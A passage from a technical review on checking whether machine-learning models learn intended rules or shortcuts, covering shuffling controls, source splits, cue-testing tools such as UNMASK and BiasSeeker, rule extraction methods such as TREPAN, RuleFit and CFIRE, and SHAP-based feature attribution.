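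A score that does fall to chance when the labels are shuffled supports only the conclusion that the model's original performance was not due to chance. Shuffling breaks the labels' link with an artifact as thoroughly as their link with the rule. The library-card model's score would also fall to chance if someone shuffled the decisions on free travel, and so would the score of a model that detects undocumented high blood pressure from prescriptions. *Multiclass Machine Learning-Based Discovery of Novel Scaffold Inhibitors Targeting ALK* concludes only that its model's performance was not due to chance. *Mechanism-aware and explainable artificial intelligence for drug release prediction* goes further. It reports that its model explained only 6% to 7% of the variation after scrambling, and takes this as evidence that no information had leaked between training and test data and that the model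 had captured real structure in how drugs are released.

Scrambling the features is more informative, as a dispute in chemistry shows. In *Predicting Reaction Performance in C–N Cross-Coupling Using Machine Learning*, Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues (2018) trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict how much product a reaction would yield. Its inputs were computed properties of the ingredients, such as how their molecules vibrate. Chuang replaced these properties with random numbers and retrained the algorithm. It still made nearly the same predictions, according to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019). Chuang and Keiser's *Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning”* concluded that the original experiment could not distinguish a model trained on chemistry from one trained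 on random values.

Random numbers can work here because they identify each ingredient. As long as an ingredient keeps the same numbers throughout, the model can learn without any chemical information that, for example, reactions containing one additive usually fail. Keiser added that the control showed only that the study had failed to prove that chemical properties mattered, not that they were irrelevant.

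The original team, Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues, replied in *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”* that the chemical model did significantly better than the barcode model on out-of-sample predictions. Abigail Doyle, who led the team, told Chemistry World that the barcode model can't make predictions for compounds missing from its training data. Both sides can be right, because a good score on compounds that also appear in the training data is no evidence that the model used chemistry, but an advantage on new compounds is.

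### Splitting the data by source

In a source split, researchers keep every case from some sources, such as particular hospitals, publishers or compounds, out of training and test the model only on those cases. A random split puts cases from the same source into both the training and the test data, so a model can score better by recognising the source. Much lower accuracy on a source split than on a random split suggests that the model relied on something peculiar to the sources it was trained on, although the new cases may also just be harder.

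If the score holds up on data from new sources, the model didn't depend on cues limited to its training sources, but it may still depend on an artifact that all the sources share. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that two hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI scored 64% and 72% on SNLI's own test pairs, but 82% and 88% on pairs whose hypotheses GPT-4 had written. The artifact became more useful to the classifiers, even though replacing human writers with a language model seems like a thorough change of source.

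### Testing suspected cues one by one

None of these controls tells researchers which cue a particular model uses. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for cues in text and then test whether the model depends on them. Their system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, reads small batches of training examples without labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the hypothesis contains "no" or "never".
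2. The system runs these expressions on labelled examples. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. It screens the model on cases where the cue is present but the correct label contradicts it.
4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the cue while keeping the correct label, and the system measures how the model's output changes.

The third step uses these cases because a model that follows the rule and a model that follows the cue give the same answer whenever the two agree. Suppose that the cue is a negation in the hypothesis and the associated label is "contradiction". The following counts are invented, and every pair has some other correct label:

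| Pairs whose correct label is not "contradiction" | Number of pairs | Model answers "contradiction" | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a negation | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Without a negation | 2,000 | 160 | 8% |

A one-sided two-proportion test measures how surprising this gap would be if negation made no difference. It is one-sided because only a higher rate in the first row would suggest reliance on the cue. The overall rate is 220/2,400, or *r* = 0.0917. The standard error of the difference is

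√[*r*(1 − *r*)(1/400 + 1/2,000)] = 0.0158.

The difference of 0.07 is therefore *z* = 0.07/0.0158 = 4.4 standard errors. A difference that large would occur by chance about five times in a million. UNMASK requires a probability below 0.01, so this cue would pass. With a tenth as many pairs and the same two rates, *z* would be 1.4 and the probability 0.08, so the cue would fail.

Passing doesn't prove that the negation caused the errors, since sentences with negations may be harder for other reasons, so the fourth step edits the texts to remove the cue. A program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited pair without seeing the intended label. A cue counts as a confirmed shortcut if removing it lowers the tested model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired test finds the drop significant.

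Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI, then applied this method to them. Earlier researchers had already studied shortcuts in both of these older language models. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, of which the system kept ten. All ten passed the screen for both models, and tests with edited texts confirmed nine cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing word overlap had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "entailment" by 15 points on average. Results on a separate test set, HANS, support this finding for BERT, which was right on only 9.5% of the HANS pairs with high word overlap but no entailment.

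The cue that failed the test for both models was "always", "all" or "every" in the premise combined with "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest association with its label of the ten cues, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as proof that a model doesn't always use a strong correlation in the data. The evidence for this is thin. Removing the cue lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as removing ordinary negation words, which passed with 7.9 points. But the test had only 27 edited pairs for this cue, compared with 421 for negation words.

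The edits are imperfect. In the published example, a hypothesis denies that temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version says that they "cannot" take it because the style "is unknown". The program accepts this edit because "cannot" isn't on its list of negation words, but the sentence still contains a negation. If a model responds to negation in general, such edits will understate its reliance on negation. The edits also removed four suspected cues from this pair at once, which can overstate the effect of each. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

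Film reviews provided a check for false alarms. Words such as "excellent" predict a positive label, but they aren't artifacts because they are part of what the task measures. The system found 20 such patterns in two collections and could test 13 of them on BERT. It confirmed none, though Ravuru and Srivastava trained only one model for each collection.

### Naming a shortcut in sound

Some cues cannot be written as a test on words. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for shortcuts in models that classify sounds. They planted five correlations by choosing training clips in which the target sound always came with another, such as applause with laughter. For comparison, they trained a second set of models on clips without the accompanying sound.

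One method finds which parts of an audio clip most affect a model's output by silencing different parts or adding noise to them and recording how the output changes. It keeps the most influential tenth of the clip, and six audio-language models describe it. Another language model then looks for concepts that recur across 30 clips of the same class, and the method keeps those that at least three of the six models agree on.

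Bolaños and colleagues also independently determined which shortcuts the models had learned, by testing each model with and without the accompanying sound. Each score below is the mean of the model's recall on target clips and its recall on all other clips, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Target and accompanying sound | Score with accompanying sound | Score without it | Concept matching the accompanying sound |
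| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | "Laughter" (5 of 6) |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | "Male speech" (5 of 6) |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | "Speaking" (4 of 6) |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | "Continuous sound" (3 of 6) |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | None |

The first four drops are statistically significant. The non-target clips were the same in both tests, so each drop comes entirely from the target clips, where recall fell by twice the amount shown (about 54 percentage points for liquid). The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, it found only "continuous sound", and someone would have to listen to the clips to trace that to the wind.

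The method raised no false alarms about the planted sounds. It reported no clock for the dog model, which had not learned that shortcut, and none of the accompanying sounds for the comparison models. But it produced other odd concepts. For the comparison model trained on applause, "beep" received more votes than "applause", and Bolaños and colleagues traced the beep to music that the method had cut off abruptly. They knew which sounds they had planted, but an auditor who didn't would have to investigate the beep as well. Five cases are too few to estimate how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

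### Ranking the fields of network traffic

Some methods find artifacts from the data alone, without a trained model. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that identify which application sent a stream of encrypted internet traffic. The content is unreadable, but each packet has a header with fields such as addresses, port numbers and timestamps. A field may identify the application only because of how the dataset was recorded, for instance if each application always contacted the same address.

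Their tool, BiasSeeker, scores each field *X* by its adjusted mutual information with the label *Y*:

AMI = (*I* − *E*) / (max(*H*(*X*), *H*(*Y*)) − *E*).

Here *I* is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label. *H* is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the field or the label, and *E* is the mutual information expected if the values were shuffled at random. Subtracting *E* matters for fields with many values. A serial number that is different for every packet identifies every label in the dataset, but it would also do so after any shuffle, so *I* equals *E* and the score is 0. A field that corresponds exactly to the label scores 1.

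People then inspect the highest-scoring fields and decide which are likely artifacts. Across 19 public datasets, addresses and ports consistently ranked near the top. To see whether models used the suspicious fields, Wang and colleagues blanked or randomised them in six datasets and measured accuracy again. Randomising addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of NetMamba, a network pretrained on traffic, from 39.1% to 25.5% on a ransomware dataset and from 88.5% to 78.2% on one with traffic through private networks. Its accuracy fell by less than five points on the other four datasets. Wang and colleagues report that removing server names lowered accuracy just as consistently, but in their own figures accuracy sometimes rose.

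They also compared traffic from the same applications on a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one, which is a form of source split. Window size, a field for how much data a computer is ready to receive, was distributed very differently on the two networks. Its divergence was 2.36, where 0 means identical, compared with about 0.05 for packet length. A model that relies on window size may therefore be recognising the network instead of the application. Because nobody planted these artifacts, the study can't show how many BiasSeeker missed. Whether a field is an artifact also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues consider the server name a legitimate clue for identifying applications but a fragile one for detecting malware, whose makers can change it.

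### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Wang and colleagues argue that a model can exploit a field only if the field by itself carries some information about the label, so that shortcuts should appear near the top of their ranking. This isn't true of cues that work only in combination. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, constructed a counterexample by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis:

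| Code word in premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so each has zero mutual information with the label, and a model that sees only one of the sentences learns nothing from its code word. But the two code words together always determine the label.

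Feng and colleagues found a milder version in real data. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, solving 15% of the pairs it had got wrong. In one of these, the word "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children in the training data smile at cameras. Pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong can therefore still contain artifacts.

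UNMASK has a similar limit, because it can find only cues that someone can write as a line of code, which excludes topic and style. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran its search on RewardBench2, a collection of better and worse chatbot responses. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns was significantly associated with the better response. They say they can't tell whether this part has no surface cues or only cues that their expressions can't describe.

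A search that finds no shortcuts is more reassuring when it covers more of the possible ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all models use a shortcut, and that a search finds 80% of the shortcuts it covers and never raises a false alarm. If it covers every shortcut, a clean result lowers the probability that a model uses one from 50% to about 17%. If it covers only half of them, the probability falls only to 37.5%. In practice nobody knows the coverage, because calculating it would require a list of all the possible artifacts.

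A model can miss a rule without using any artifact, so even a search that found every artifact could not establish that the model had learned the rule. Bench-Capon's networks, for instance, relied on some of the benefit's real conditions and ignored others, so a search for artifacts would probably have found nothing wrong.

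## What do rules extracted from a model show?

Rule extraction also lets researchers study a model without first listing the rules or cues to test. They fit a surrogate to the model's outputs across the whole range of inputs, then read the surrogate's rules, which may include a condition or cue that nobody thought to test.

### How extraction works

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect input cases, either real ones or new ones generated for the purpose.
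2. Run the model on each case and record its output as the label, in place of the true label.
3. Fit a readable surrogate, such as a decision tree, to these labels.
4. Prune the surrogate by removing conditions and rules that contribute little.
5. On fresh cases, measure the surrogate's fidelity, its coverage (the share of cases to which at least one rule applies) and its size (the number of rules and of conditions in each).

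An early example is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s to turn a neural network into a decision tree. The tree sends each case down a path of yes-or-no questions. Fewer cases remain further down each path, so TREPAN generates more there and uses the network to label them. It chooses their feature values at random so that they satisfy every condition on the path so far (Vilone and Longo, 2021, *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*).

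This helps with rules that rarely decide a case. Few random applicants for Bench-Capon's welfare benefit meet conditions 2 to 5, so purely random queries would reveal little about how a network treats the age of people who are otherwise eligible. Once a TREPAN tree has split on those four conditions, every new query at the end of the path that requires all four will meet them.

TREPAN's questions can also take the form "are at least *m* of these *n* statements true?". A single question of this kind can express the benefit's contributions rule, which requires at least four paid years out of the last five. A tree that tests one year at a time needs 15 end points to express the same rule.

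To decide where to grow next, TREPAN computes for each end point

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive there and fidelity refers to those cases only. The product is the share of all cases on which the tree and the network disagree at that point. TREPAN expands the largest first and stops at a size the user sets, so it may never reach a disagreement that affects few cases.

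How researchers generate the cases matters too. *Improved prediction rule ensembling through model-based data generation* (2021) uses a procedure, inspired by Craven and Shavlik's, that draws each feature separately. This preserves the distribution of each feature but loses the relations between them. It helps extraction by producing informative cases that the real data lack, such as the 70-year-old without a library card. But it also produces impossible cases, such as a 12-year-old with five years of contributions, and the surrogate may use some of its rules to fit whatever the model outputs for them. Fidelity on generated cases can therefore differ from fidelity on real ones.

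### RuleFit

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced RuleFit, which takes its rules from many small trees instead of one. The algorithm boosts the trees, fitting each new one to what the earlier ones left unexplained. Every point in a tree except its starting point gives one rule, made of the conditions on the path to it, so a tree with *t* end points gives 2(*t* − 1) rules. A rule *r*ₖ(*x*) equals 1 if case *x* meets all its conditions and 0 otherwise. In one of their examples, the rule covers people who are aged 18 to 33, unmarried and renting, and meeting it raises the odds of visiting bars and nightclubs.

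The prediction is a weighted sum of the rules:

*F*(*x*) = *a*₀ + Σₖ *a*ₖ*r*ₖ(*x*).

A LASSO regression chooses the weights that minimise

Σᵢ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *F*(*x*ᵢ)) + λ Σₖ |*a*ₖ|.

The first sum measures how far the predictions are from the labels *y*ᵢ. The second penalises large weights, and a larger λ sets more of them to exactly zero, which removes the corresponding rules. RuleFit can also include linear terms, as in the version in *Causal rule ensemble approach for multi-arm data* (2025).

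The model adds its rules together, so no rule can be interpreted on its own. Take *F* = −1 + 2*r*₁ − 2*r*₂, where *r*₁ is "60 or over", *r*₂ is "a man under 65", and a positive total means that the applicant passes. A woman of 62 scores 1, a man of 62 scores −1 and a man of 65 scores 1. The formula exactly matches the benefit's age-gender rule, under which women qualify at 60 and men at 65, but someone who read only *r*₁ might conclude that men also qualify at 60.

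### Merging explanations of single cases

Other methods begin with local explanations, each covering one output of the model. Anchors, for example, searches for a few conditions that are enough to keep the output the same while the other features vary. GLocalX, from 2021, merges such local rules into a smaller set for the whole model.

Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024), in *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, compared GLocalX with Anchors and with their own method, CEGA, on 20 datasets. GLocalX had significantly lower fidelity than either. On a census dataset about income, Anchors agreed with the model on 91% of cases, using 378 rules. GLocalX agreed on 85% with 23 rules, but those rules covered only 30% of the cases. CEGA agreed on 88% with seven rules that covered all the cases. Alkhatib and colleagues used a statistical classifier, naive Bayes, to turn each set of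 rules into predictions, so the fidelity figures depend on the classifier as well as the rules.

A newer method is CFIRE, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*. It builds a rule for each class, meaning each possible output of the model:

1. It collects the cases that the model assigns to the class, whatever their true labels.
2. For each case, a local explainer scores the features, and CFIRE marks as important those with more than 1% of the total.
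3. It looks for sets of features that are important together in at least 1% of these cases. It keeps a set only if adding any other feature would lose some of the cases that support it. If sex is important whenever age is, for instance, it drops "age" and keeps "age and sex".
4. For each set, it finds the smallest box, with one range per feature, that contains the supporting cases. If the box also contains cases that the model assigns to other classes, a decision tree of at most seven levels divides it into smaller boxes.
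5. It adds boxes one by one, each time favouring the box that covers the most remaining cases. The final rule assigns the class to any case that lies in at least one chosen box.

Müller and colleagues trained 50 networks on each of 14 datasets. They ran CFIRE on each network with three local explainers (KernelSHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients) and kept the rule set that scored best on the input cases. For all but 13 of the 700 networks, CFIRE produced at least one rule per class and did better than chance. But the rules' mean F1 score against the networks' outputs ranged from 0.96 on a breast-cancer dataset to 0.41 on an artificial one, so some of the rule sets described their networks poorly.

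Scores also depend heavily on the set-up. On data about blood donors, Alkhatib and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.86 for CEGA, while Müller and colleagues, who explained a different kind of model, report 0.09.

### Measuring the quality of extracted rules

Vilone and Longo compared TREPAN with four other extractors on neural networks trained on 15 public datasets. They used eight measures:

| Measure | What it records |
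| --- | --- |
| Number of rules | Size of the rule set |
| Average rule length | Conditions per rule |
| Completeness | Share of cases that some rule covers (coverage) |
| Overlap | How far different rules cover the same cases |
| Fraction of classes | Share of the possible outputs that some rule predicts |
| Correctness | Agreement with the true labels |
| Fidelity | Agreement with the model |
| Robustness | Whether the rules' outputs survive small changes to the input |

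No extraction method was consistently best. C4.5Rule-PANE did best on fidelity and correctness but produced by far the most rules. TREPAN produced small sets of non-overlapping rules, but they predicted every class on only five datasets. REFNE, which allows at most three conditions per rule, found no acceptable rule for a chess endgame. A Friedman test, which checks whether methods' rankings differ more than chance would explain, gave a probability below 0.05 on one of 15 datasets.

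The five methods may still differ in fidelity, because the test pooled ranks across all eight measures. A method that came first on fidelity and last on size ended up in the middle. The statistic for all datasets together, −1,414, must be a mistake, since a Friedman statistic cannot be negative.

Fidelity and correctness were strongly correlated. Vilone and Longo attribute this to the networks' accuracy, since 12 of the 15 classified more than 70% of cases correctly. The more accurate a model is, the more its outputs match the true labels, and the easier it is to confuse a description of the outputs with a description of the labels.

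### Rules of the data and rules of the model

RuleFit and tree-learning programs accept any column of labels, so the rules they produce describe a model only if the column holds that model's outputs. Rules fitted to the true labels describe the data. Friedman and Popescu fitted RuleFit to the true labels because they wanted an accurate, readable predictor. To explain another model *f*, a researcher has to replace each true label *y*ᵢ with the model's output *f*(*x*ᵢ).

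Someone who extracts rules from the true labels instead of the model's predictions can wrongly conclude that the model learned a rule. For example, Bench-Capon's type A networks ignored the age limit, but an extractor given the true labels of type B cases could easily find it.

In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, Takemura and Inoue (2024) measured both how closely rules match a model and how well they predict the data. One of their datasets shows how far these two measures can diverge. It holds census records of 299,285 people, about 6% of whom earned more than $50,000. They trained a random forest to identify the high earners and compared it with a RuleFit model built on a forest. The two models agreed on 96% of cases, but RuleFit found 17 times as large a share of the true high earners as the forest did. Of the people RuleFit labelled high earners,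 the forest gave only 5% the same label.

Those figures imply that the forest labelled about 0.2% of people as high earners, while the rules labelled about 4%. A surrogate that labelled nobody as a high earner would have had a fidelity of about 99.8%, higher than RuleFit's. Anyone who read the rules as a description of the forest would have thought the forest had learned to recognise high earners, when it had mostly learned to predict that people were not high earners.

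Pruning the rules can also cause confusion. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie extracted rules from two clinical networks, one that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant and one that detects diabetes. They fitted a decision tree to each network's outputs, then tried several ways of shortening the list of rules. The table gives accuracy on the true labels.

| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
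| --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 14 rules, 89% | 31 rules, 72% |
| After removing three "harmful" rules | 11 rules, 92% | 28 rules, 73% |
| Rules chosen by feature importance, then checked | 5 rules, 90% | 11 rules, 66% |
| Rules chosen by Shapley values | 4 rules, 92% | 8 rules, 73% |

A rule counted as harmful if removing it raised accuracy. This test suits someone who wants a good classifier, but a rule that lowers accuracy may exactly describe a mistake the network makes, and deleting it then hides the mistake.

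Alsowail and colleagues define fidelity and list it among their measures, but report no value for it. The accuracies of the network and the rules set only loose limits on fidelity. With two classes, a network and a rule set with accuracies *A* and *B* agree on at least *A* + *B* − 1 of the cases, if they never make the same mistake, and on at most 1 − |*A* − *B*|, if one makes all the mistakes of the other. The four breast-cancer rules therefore agree with their network on between 86% and 98% of cases. The eight diabetes rules agree with theirs on between 50% and 96%, so they could describe the network well or hardly at all.

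### How a surrogate with 98% fidelity can misstate a rule

Even rules fitted to the right labels can be wrong about the conditions that matter. Suppose that a model for free travel approves everyone aged 65 or over, and also anyone younger who has a disability permit. After pruning, its surrogate is "yes if 65 or over, otherwise no". On 10,000 applications they compare as follows:

| Applicants | Number | Model | Surrogate |
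| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 or over | 3,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Under 65 with a permit | 200 | Yes | No |
| Under 65 without a permit | 6,800 | No | No |

The surrogate matches the model on 9,800 of 10,000 cases, a fidelity of 98%, but on none of the 200 cases that the permit decides. A second rule, "yes if the applicant has a permit", would raise fidelity to 100%, but a researcher who prunes any rule that adds less than three percentage points would delete it.

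If the regulations grant free travel to permit holders, the reader will wrongly conclude that the model misses an exception it applies perfectly. If they don't, the reader will approve a model that wrongly accepts 200 people. Measuring fidelity separately on the cases that each rule decides would expose the error either way.

### Different rules with equal fidelity

Correlated features cause a different problem, because several surrogates can then fit equally well. Imagine a model that approves only people who are 65 or over and also draw a pension:

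| Applicants | Number | Model | Surrogate A: "65 or over" | Surrogate B: "draws a pension" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 or over, pension | 4,900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 65 or over, no pension | 100 | No | Yes | No |
| Under 65, pension | 100 | No | No | Yes |
| Under 65, no pension | 4,900 | No | No | No |

Both surrogates have a fidelity of 99%, but they name different features and contradict each other on 200 cases. Neither is the model's rule. Querying the model on more people who meet just one of the conditions would show whether a surrogate matches that rule, which fidelity on the original file can't show.

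If two features always move together, real cases can't separate them. In the blood-donor data, each donation is 250 cubic centimetres, so "has given more than 4,625 cubic centimetres" and "has donated at least 19 times" pick out the same people. Software often picks one such feature without reporting the choice. The RuleFit program in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019) keeps only one rule from each perfectly correlated group. This changes which feature the reader sees but not the predictions.

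CFIRE produced a real example on the same data. For a single network that predicts whether someone will donate again, Müller and colleagues print the rules it found with two different local explainers:

| Local explainer | Rule for "will not donate" | Rule for "will donate" | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | Total given is 250–4,250 | Last donation 1–4 months ago, and total given is 1,250–8,500 | 0.899 |
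| Integrated Gradients | Last donation 0–23 months ago, and first donation 2–98 months ago | Total given is 4,625–8,500 | 0.895 |

The time since the last donation is part of the rule for donating in one set and of the rule for not donating in the other. A reader would come away with two different ideas of the network, and the scores give no reason to prefer either. (Elsewhere in the paper the score for the LIME rules is 0.835, so the match may be less close than it looks.)

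### Do the same rules come back?

A simple check on extracted rules is to repeat the extraction on slightly different data and see whether the rules change. Single trees do badly on this check. *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier finding that removing 2–3% of the training data can give a tree quite a different structure. It adds that RuleFit and a similar method, Node harvest, give different rules even when rerun on the same data, because both grow their trees with some randomness.

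Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, put numbers on this for eight datasets. They divided each one into ten parts, fitted the rules ten times with a different part left out, and compared every pair of resulting lists by

stability = 2 × (rules in both lists) / (total length of the two lists).

Identical lists score 1, and two lists of 25 rules that have five in common score 0.2. Any two of the ten training sets share 89% of their cases. The second column below gives the range over all eight datasets. The other columns are for a single dataset, which records how diabetes progressed in 442 patients.

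| Method | Stability, all datasets | Stability, diabetes | Rules, diabetes | Variance left unexplained, diabetes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RuleFit | 0.18–0.59 | 0.18 | 25 | 0.55 |
| Node harvest | 0.23–0.52 | 0.39 | 42 | 0.58 |
| SIRUS | 0.58–0.96 | 0.69 | 12 | 0.56 |

When a tenth of the data changed, RuleFit replaced about four fifths of its rules but still predicted as well as a random forest. Bénard and colleagues attribute this to the LASSO, which is unstable when choosing among strongly correlated rules. *FIRE* (2023) likewise reports that ensembles of shallow trees contain many correlated rules and that the LASSO selects poorly among them.

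The SIRUS method keeps the rules that occur most often in a random forest. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) similarly favours rules whose splits recur in the forest's other rules. SIRUS gains stability but loses some accuracy. On housing data, its six rules left 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 16% for RuleFit's 54. SIRUS also allows only nine thresholds per feature, at the points that divide the data into tenths. This makes the same rule more likely to reappear, but the rule can be consistently wrong. For example, an age limit of 65 will appear as 63 or 68 if that is the nearest dividing point.

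All these rules describe data, since the researchers fitted them to true labels. When researchers extract rules from a fixed model instead, they can use it to label as many new cases as they want, and larger samples should reduce the variation. But larger samples can't remove ambiguity between features that always vary together. Müller and colleagues examined variation between models and found that CFIRE's scores differed little among the 50 networks for each dataset. However, different rules can have equal scores, as the blood-donor example shows.

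### Comparing extracted rules with domain rules

Someone who knows the domain can compare the extracted rules with the domain's actual rules point by point. The examples below are from the welfare benefit, and each query concerns an applicant who meets all the other conditions.

| Point of comparison | Domain rule | Possible mismatch in the extracted rules | Query that checks the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
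| Features | Twelve features matter | A rule uses one of the 52 noise features | Change only that feature |
| Direction | Capital must be below £3,000 | A rule favours more capital | Try £1,000 and £5,000 |
| Threshold | Women qualify at 60 | Women qualify at 45 | Try women of 44, 45, 59 and 60 |
| Exception | Out-patients must live at least 50 miles away | Everyone must live within 50 miles | Try out-patients at 20 and 80 miles |
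| Missing condition | Four of five contributions paid | No rule mentions contributions | Try an applicant who has paid none |

The comparison has to allow for how each method writes its rules. CFIRE draws the smallest box around the cases in its data, so "65 or over" might come out as "66 to 93" if the data include nobody aged 65 and nobody older than 93. In RuleFit, a negative weight doesn't always mean that a condition makes the outcome less likely. According to Bénard and colleagues, overlap between rules can turn some weights negative, which is why SIRUS forbids negative weights. A condition may also be missing from the rules because the model doesn't use it or because someone pruned it.

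Vilone and Longo note that a conflict between extracted rules and expert knowledge can be an essential sign of a fault in the model. The conflict alone doesn't prove a fault, because the surrogate may be wrong about the model. The queries in the last column test which of them is wrong. Suppose the surrogate accepts women from 45, which suggests querying the model about an otherwise eligible woman of 50. If the model accepts her, that one case proves that it doesn't apply the age limit correctly. If the model refuses her, the surrogate is wrong about the model at that age.

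Such a conflict counts against the model only if the domain rule is right. A regulation is right by definition, but experts' beliefs may be wrong. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) applied RuleFit to intensive-care records and used the resulting rules to draw out what clinicians know. If a clinician disagrees with one of these rules, either could be wrong. Because RuleFit learned from patients' outcomes, the disagreement is about the data, not about another model.

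A match proves much less than a confirmed conflict. The surrogate may have picked the correct feature from a correlated pair while the model uses the other one, or pruning may have removed the rule that would have shown the model's error. High fidelity narrows these possibilities but excludes them only if the researcher can test every possible input. The Dutch tort-law domain has only 1,024 possible cases, and a surrogate that agreed with a network on all of them would fully describe its outputs. But a tester who can run every case can compare the network with the law directly, without a surrogate.

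## What do feature-attribution rankings show?

Extracted rules contain thresholds and exceptions that a reader can compare with those in the domain's rules, but a feature attribution contains only one score per feature. Researchers usually rank the features by score and take the top ones to be what the model has learned. At best, such a ranking is evidence that the model uses the right features, which is the weakest version of the claim that it has learned a rule.

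### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its scores from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. Each player's share is the average amount they add when the players join one at a time, taken over every possible order. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this method to a model's output for a single case, with the features as players.

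Let *F* be the set of all features, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's expected output when only the features in the subset *S* have the values they have in this case. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over all subsets *S* that don't contain *i*. The second bracket is what feature *i* adds to *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, so the formula matches the one in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), which averages over orders directly. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

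φ₁ = ½[*v*({1}) − *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2})].

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) points out that the Shapley values for a case add up to the difference between the model's output for that case and its average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with this property and two others: an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every subset of the other features as before. These properties make the division of the output fair, but they don't guarantee that anyone can work out the model's rule from the scores.

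### From single outputs to a ranking

An exact calculation needs *v*(*S*) for every subset, and the 64 features of the welfare-benefit data have about 18 billion billion subsets. Software therefore works with a sample. For each sampled subset, it keeps the case's own values for the features in the subset, fills in the others from a collection of other cases called the background data, and averages the model's outputs. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose estimator, then fits a linear model to these averages, with one term for the presence of each feature. With *M* features, a subset of size *k* gets the weight

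(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)],

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of subsets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values when the fit includes every subset.

Researchers rank features for the whole model by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over many cases. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative contributions from cancelling out, but it discards their direction. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg write in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) that scientists widely use such averages, although SHAP was designed to explain single outputs.

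LIME also explains one output at a time. It makes altered copies of a case, runs the predictive model on them, and fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. It sets the weights and the penalty on extra terms by rule of thumb, so its coefficients generally differ from Shapley values and need not add up to the predictive model's output.

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among all the cases in a test set and records how far accuracy falls. Accuracy is calculated from the correct labels, so this method measures how much a feature helps the model predict correctly. SHAP and LIME instead measure how much a feature changes the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

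### Three rules with the same ranking

As an example, three models use the same two independent features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each equal to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The first model computes AND, which is 1 only if both features are 1. The second computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one feature is 1, and the third computes XNOR, which is 1 if the features are equal.

The average output of AND is ¼. Knowing that one feature is 1 raises the expected output to ½, and knowing that it is 0 lowers it to 0. When both features are 1, the Shapley value of *x*₁ is therefore

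φ₁ = ½(½ − ¼) + ½(1 − ½) = ⅜.

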